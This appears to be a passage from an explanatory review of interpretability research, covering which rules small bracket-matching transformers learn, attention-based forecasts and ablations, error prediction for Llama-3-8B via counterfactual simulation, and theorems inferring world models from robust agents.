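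The researchers then tried 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. A network that checks nesting should reject them all, while one that compares totals should accept them all. Of the networks tested, 66 accepted every string, 28 rejected at least 90%, and only three rejected every one.

Another 18 networks rejected about 55%, which is close to chance, but they agreed almost perfectly on which strings to reject. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise.

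| String | In training? | Equal totals? | Properly nested? | Starts with an opening bracket? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `(()(` | yes | no | no | yes |
| `())(` | no | yes | no | yes |
| `))((` | no | yes | no | no |

The first-symbol rule classifies every nested string correctly but only half of the others, so it would score 75% on familiar data. The 18 networks must therefore use a better rule on familiar strings and fall back on the first symbol only when a string is unfamiliar. Testing them only on strings like `))((` would suggest that they check nesting, while testing them only on strings like `())(` would suggest that they compare totals.

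Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is left over from early training and that later learning suppressed it only on familiar strings. Many one-layer networks that ended up comparing totals had also rejected about 55% of the unfamiliar strings earlier in training. All 18 networks that kept the heuristic had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which may remove unneeded parts of a network. This explanation fits the evidence well, but the researchers inferred the leftover circuit from the networks' behaviour and did not locate it.

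They also conclude that each network follows one rule or another, not a mixture, which seems too strong. By their own measure, 53% of the networks settled near one extreme, rejecting at most 20% or at least 80% of the unfamiliar strings. Even counting the 18 first-symbol networks, about two in five networks fit none of the three rules neatly.

### Depth, weight decay and chance

Depth had a large effect on which rule a network learned. No one-layer network learned to check nesting. Two-layer networks tended towards checking nesting, and only 2% leaned towards comparing totals. Three-layer networks varied the most, and 20 of the 90 accepted more than 90% of the unfamiliar strings. The number of attention heads made no detectable difference.

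Weight decay made comparing totals more common in one-layer and three-layer networks but made nesting more common in two-layer ones. If weight decay favours simple rules, which rule is simpler must depend on the network's depth. This is a further reason to doubt that anyone can predict the rule from a single measure of simplicity.

Chance also affected the results, and in some cases changing only the starting parameters or only the order of the data changed the share of strings a network rejected by more than 90 percentage points. LSTMs were more consistent, and all of them rejected more than 60% of the unfamiliar strings, perhaps because a running count suits a network that carries a summary from one symbol to the next.

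### Forecasting the rule from familiar strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues next asked whether they could tell which rule a network follows without showing it any unfamiliar strings. They examined attention from the marker at the end of each string, where the network gives its answer. In `()))`, for example, the running count is 1, 0, −1, −2, which is negative at the last two brackets. If a head gives 45% of its attention to each of those two brackets and 5% to each of the others, a threshold between 5% and 45% separates the negative positions from the rest. The researchers called a head hierarchical if its attention could be separated this way in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

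Networks with a hierarchical head were predicted to check nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head. Finding a hierarchical head is therefore good evidence that a network checks nesting, but its absence is weaker evidence that the network doesn't.

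Attention patterns are only worth examining if they add something to what the experimenter already knows. The researchers compared three sources of information by their AUC on networks left out of the analysis:

| Information used | New networks of random designs | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
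| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

If other networks of the same design have already been tested, knowing a network's design is more useful for predicting its failures than examining its internals. This knowledge is almost useless for a new design, but the network's attention patterns still help.

The general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, didn't use the running count. They worked as well as the hierarchical heads, so the forecast doesn't depend on the researchers' account of what the heads do. But that account could be applied to a single network, while the statistics need a population of networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings is already known.

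### Patterns that suppress the rule they predict

To test whether the networks used these patterns, the researchers forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but the effects on unfamiliar strings were large and depended on the type of head.

Violation-detecting heads always attend more to positions where the count is negative. Ablating their attention patterns made networks with these heads reject fewer badly ordered strings, as expected if the heads help check nesting. Sign-matching heads attend more to negative positions only when the final count is negative, and otherwise attend more to non-negative ones. Ablating their attention patterns made networks with these heads reject more badly ordered strings, so the heads made the networks worse at checking nesting even though their presence predicted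 it.

A plausible reason is that every unfamiliar string has a final count of zero. In `())(`, the count is negative only at the third bracket, which is the one position that shows the string is badly nested. A sign-matching head attends to the other three brackets and gives the third little weight, whereas uniform attention gives it a quarter of the weight.

This result holds when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. But when they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the forecast, ablation tended to make networks with either type of head worse at rejecting badly ordered strings. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to the negative positions on unfamiliar ones. The heads used for the forecast may therefore support nesting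 more often than this result suggests.

The effects of ablation on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of only 0.24. If ablating a component has no effect on familiar inputs, that is therefore weak evidence that the component won't matter on unfamiliar ones, since other components may compensate for its loss only when the input is familiar.

### Turning statements into questions

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 six-layer transformers that turned English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and in the training sentences these were the same word. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary is "doesn't", but the correct one to move is the main clause's "does".

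All 79 networks were perfect on familiar sentences and differed essentially only in their random seeds, but they again followed different rules. The researchers looked for heads in the first three layers that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, and found at least one in 59 networks. Of these, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. The published figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 did too, and about 67% of all 79. Having such a head therefore helps predict which rule a network follows, but much less than in the bracket task.

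It is also unclear what the head represents, because the main auxiliary is always the first one in familiar sentences. A head that attends to it could be following either rule. Ablating these heads changed performance on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point. The heads' attention pattern predicts to some extent which rule a model follows, but nobody has shown why.

### Predicting individual errors

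Huang and colleagues instead tried to predict whether each answer from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct. They used five tasks: working out who receives something in a sentence, checking whether a price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following instructions. For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that left the correct method the same, such as adding typos or translating names. The model made more mistakes on the changed prompts. For example, typos lowered its accuracy on the price task from 96% to 80%.

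Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still computes the variables it needs:

1. Use distributed alignment search to find where the model encodes a variable of the correct algorithm on familiar prompts.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and store the activations that encode this variable.
3. Insert them into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
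4. Measure how often the model's answers change as the algorithm predicts. If they usually do, predict that the answer to the new prompt is right.

Suppose a familiar prompt asks whether an item priced at $9 costs between $3 and $7. The answer is "no" because $9 is above the upper limit. A new prompt asks whether 6 lira is between 2 and 8 lira. If the model has correctly encoded that this price is below its upper limit, inserting that encoding while the model processes the familiar prompt should change the answer to "yes". If the answer stays "no", the model may have failed to make the comparison in lira.

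Another method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to distinguish the variable's values, such as "below the limit" and "above the limit", from the model's activations on familiar prompts. On a new prompt, the method predicts that the model will make an error if the classifier has low confidence about which value the activations encode. This takes less compute because it doesn't require running the model again on other prompts.

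Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with ordinary probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUC for four of the ten changes. For confidence, it shows the better of two measures.

| Change to the prompts | Confidence | Probe on the last token | Probe on the causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
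| Prices in a different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Facts, with different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, with a distracting addition | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Instructions, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing, however, often did worse than an ordinary probe.

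On familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation had no consistent advantage. For prices, the ordinary probe on the last token scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907. But the probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed, evidently because it relied on a proxy, signs of error specific to the familiar prompts.

The method requires researchers to know at least part of the right algorithm beforehand. For the multiple-choice questions, they knew only the steps that all such questions share, and on familiar prompts the method predicted errors slightly less well than the model's confidence did. They also chose changes that noticeably reduced accuracy, so the results may not apply to milder changes. Finding a variable that the model uses is also not enough. Some variables in early layers passed the swap tests but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computed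 them correctly whether or not its final answer was right.

Counterfactual simulation can detect that a network has failed to compute its usual variable, but it could miss that the usual variable is only a proxy for the right one. In its simplest form, the method checks whether inserting the variable from a new input into familiar inputs makes the model repeat the answer it gave to the new input. In the earlier example, an experimenter mislabels a bracket network's "equal numbers" variable as "properly nested", and the network wrongly accepts `())(`. Inserting the variable from this string into familiar strings makes the network accept them too, so the method incorrectly predicts that the original answer was right.

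### Do the two studies conflict?

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it, while Huang and colleagues found that causal variables were the best predictors. Both findings can be true because the two groups predicted different things. To tell apart networks that follow different rules, a researcher only needs a pattern that tends to develop alongside one of the rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair is linked to painkiller tolerance.

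Predicting the errors of one model is different because all its answers come from the same parameters, but a particular calculation may succeed on some inputs and fail on others. A feature outside that calculation may correlate with its success on familiar prompts but stop doing so when the prompts change.

The studies disagree about whether a forecast needs causal support. Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. The bracket results contradict this as a general rule, but they come from small networks that differ only in limited ways. A correlation found in one group of networks may fail in networks with another architecture or training set, so causal evidence seems more important when there are no similar networks to check against. Neither study tested this directly. The bracket study did not use interchange interventions to look for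 variables such as the lowest count, and Huang and colleagues did not compare networks that had learned different rules.

### What success across many changes implies

The forecasts above predict a network's behaviour from its internals. Two theorems instead infer a world model from successful behaviour. The first, which Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, concerns an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a score. Experimenters change the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value, and tell the agent what they changed. The agent must then choose well without further training.

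The skin photographs show why this requires causal knowledge. Suppose rulers appear more often with malignant lesions because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. If we tell a classifier that someone has put a ruler in every photograph, it should stop treating the ruler as evidence. If we tell it that malignant lesions have become more common, it should raise its estimates but still use the ruler. To get both cases right, it has to treat the ruler as an effect of malignancy, not a cause. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains that the same argument applies to the causes of each variable, then to their causes, until it covers everything that affects the score.

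The proof recovers probabilities by finding where the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a light is on, and the light is on with probability p. We tell the agent that we will turn the light off with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The light is then on with probability p(1 − q), so the best guess changes from "on" to "off" when this falls below ½. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

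For almost all tasks of this kind, the decisions of a perfect agent determine the full causal model of everything that affects the score. The decisions of a nearly perfect agent determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links. Both results require the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe, and with random mixtures of these changes. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, so it doesn't cover moves in a game or turns on a route. Richens and Everitt expected this restriction could be removed, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes such an extension.

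### What success at many goals implies

The second theorem, from *General agents contain world models*, does cover agents whose actions change the environment. It varies the goal rather than the environment. The environment must have a finite number of states, all observable by the agent and reachable from one another, with fixed probabilities of moving between them. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

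The proof again relies on finding where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a robot's attempt to step forward succeeds with probability 0.8. We let it choose between two goals: press a left button and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts, or press a right button and then succeed more than k times. The chance of at most seven successes is 32%, and the chance of at most eight is 62%. A perfect agent therefore presses right when k is 7 and left when k is 8. The switch at 8 gives an estimate of 8/10, which is the true probability.

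In general, if P is the true probability of moving from one state to another after some action, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.084 when n is 51 and 0.027 when n is 501. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 51 is 0.021, about twice the probability. So an agent can meet the standard without having learned how often rare events happen, and heuristics are especially likely to fail on rare events.

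The conclusion also doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. *General agents contain world models* proves that such an agent can be optimal even if nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Judging a network by whether its next moves are legal has a similar weakness.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random. The extension requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that chooses between two goals by flipping a coin can always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices carry no information. Cifuentes also proved a version in which each goal has at most two alternative sequences of steps, so the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals.

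A further extension covers environments the agent can't fully observe. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, success still implies that it has a model of the transitions between them. The result holds because the proof defines goals by the true states and sets no time limit. After its first choice, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, and it may achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that it might fail if speed mattered.

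### How much the theorems prove

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a world model if someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. This is weaker than the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which requires a simple function that reads the state from the activations. A huge lookup table of the best action for every goal would contain a world model in this sense, even if no part of it represented the environment in a usable form. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan.

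The abilities the theorem requires also come close to assuming its conclusion. An agent that always chooses correctly between "at most k successes" and "more than k", for every k, already has to respond to the probability of success. The theorem is still useful because it makes the connection between these abilities and the probabilities precise, and the method can work even when the theorem's assumptions fail. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals.

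No finite set of tests can show that a network succeeds on every change or goal the theorems require. The taxi network trained on random walks, for example, handled occasional detours but often failed when they were frequent. The theorems are more useful for predicting failure, because an agent whose choices imply a badly wrong probability for some transition must do poorly on at least one goal in the required set. That goal may be one no user would set, so researchers still need other evidence to predict failures that matter.

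### From results to the next test

The table below lists what to conclude from each pattern of results. "Robust" means that the network stays accurate on the changed inputs. A "no" in either of the first two columns is informative only if the probe or edit could have worked. It is best to test whether the network uses the representation on the changed inputs as well as the familiar ones.

| Decodable | Used | Robust | Likely diagnosis | Rival explanation | Next test |
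|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The network uses the state on the inputs tested | A proxy matches the state on these inputs too | Find inputs or swaps on which the state and the proxy disagree; search for failures with an adversary |
| Yes | Yes | No | The network has the state but loses or misuses it on unusual inputs, like the taxi network trained on random walks | The edit worked through a pathway the network doesn't normally use | Decode the state where the network fails, then restore the correct state and count the remaining failures |
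| Yes | No | Yes | The edit missed the encoding, or other components compensated | The decoded state is unused, and another rule gives the right answers | Swap a whole layer, then narrow the swap; repeat at other layers |
| Yes | No | No | The network relies mainly on a proxy, as the taxi networks trained on shortest paths may do | The network uses the state in an earlier layer, as the chess models with last-layer probes may do | Edit earlier layers; test whether the proxy predicts which inputs fail |
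| No | Yes | Yes or no | The network encodes the state in a form the probe can't read | The method used to find the edit was flexible enough to supply the answer itself | Probe for other descriptions of the state; repeat the search on a network with random parameters |
| No | No | Yes | The task needs only part of the state, or the network encodes it in another form | A proxy or lookup table covers all the inputs tested | Probe for simpler quantities, such as the legal-move set; test a wider range of inputs |
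| No | No | No | The network relies on heuristics | Both the probe and the edit missed a state that the network uses badly | List possible heuristics and test which one predicts the individual errors |

For example, suppose a probe can read the lowest running count from a bracket network, and editing that count changes the network's output on familiar strings. The network still accepts a third of the badly ordered strings, so it matches the second row. The next step is to decode the lowest count for the strings it wrongly accepts. If the decoded count is wrong, the network is tracking the state incorrectly, and restoring the correct count should fix many of the errors. If the count is right, something later in the network may be overriding it. One candidate is a leftover first-symbol rule, in which case nearly all the wrongly accepted strings should begin with an opening bracket.
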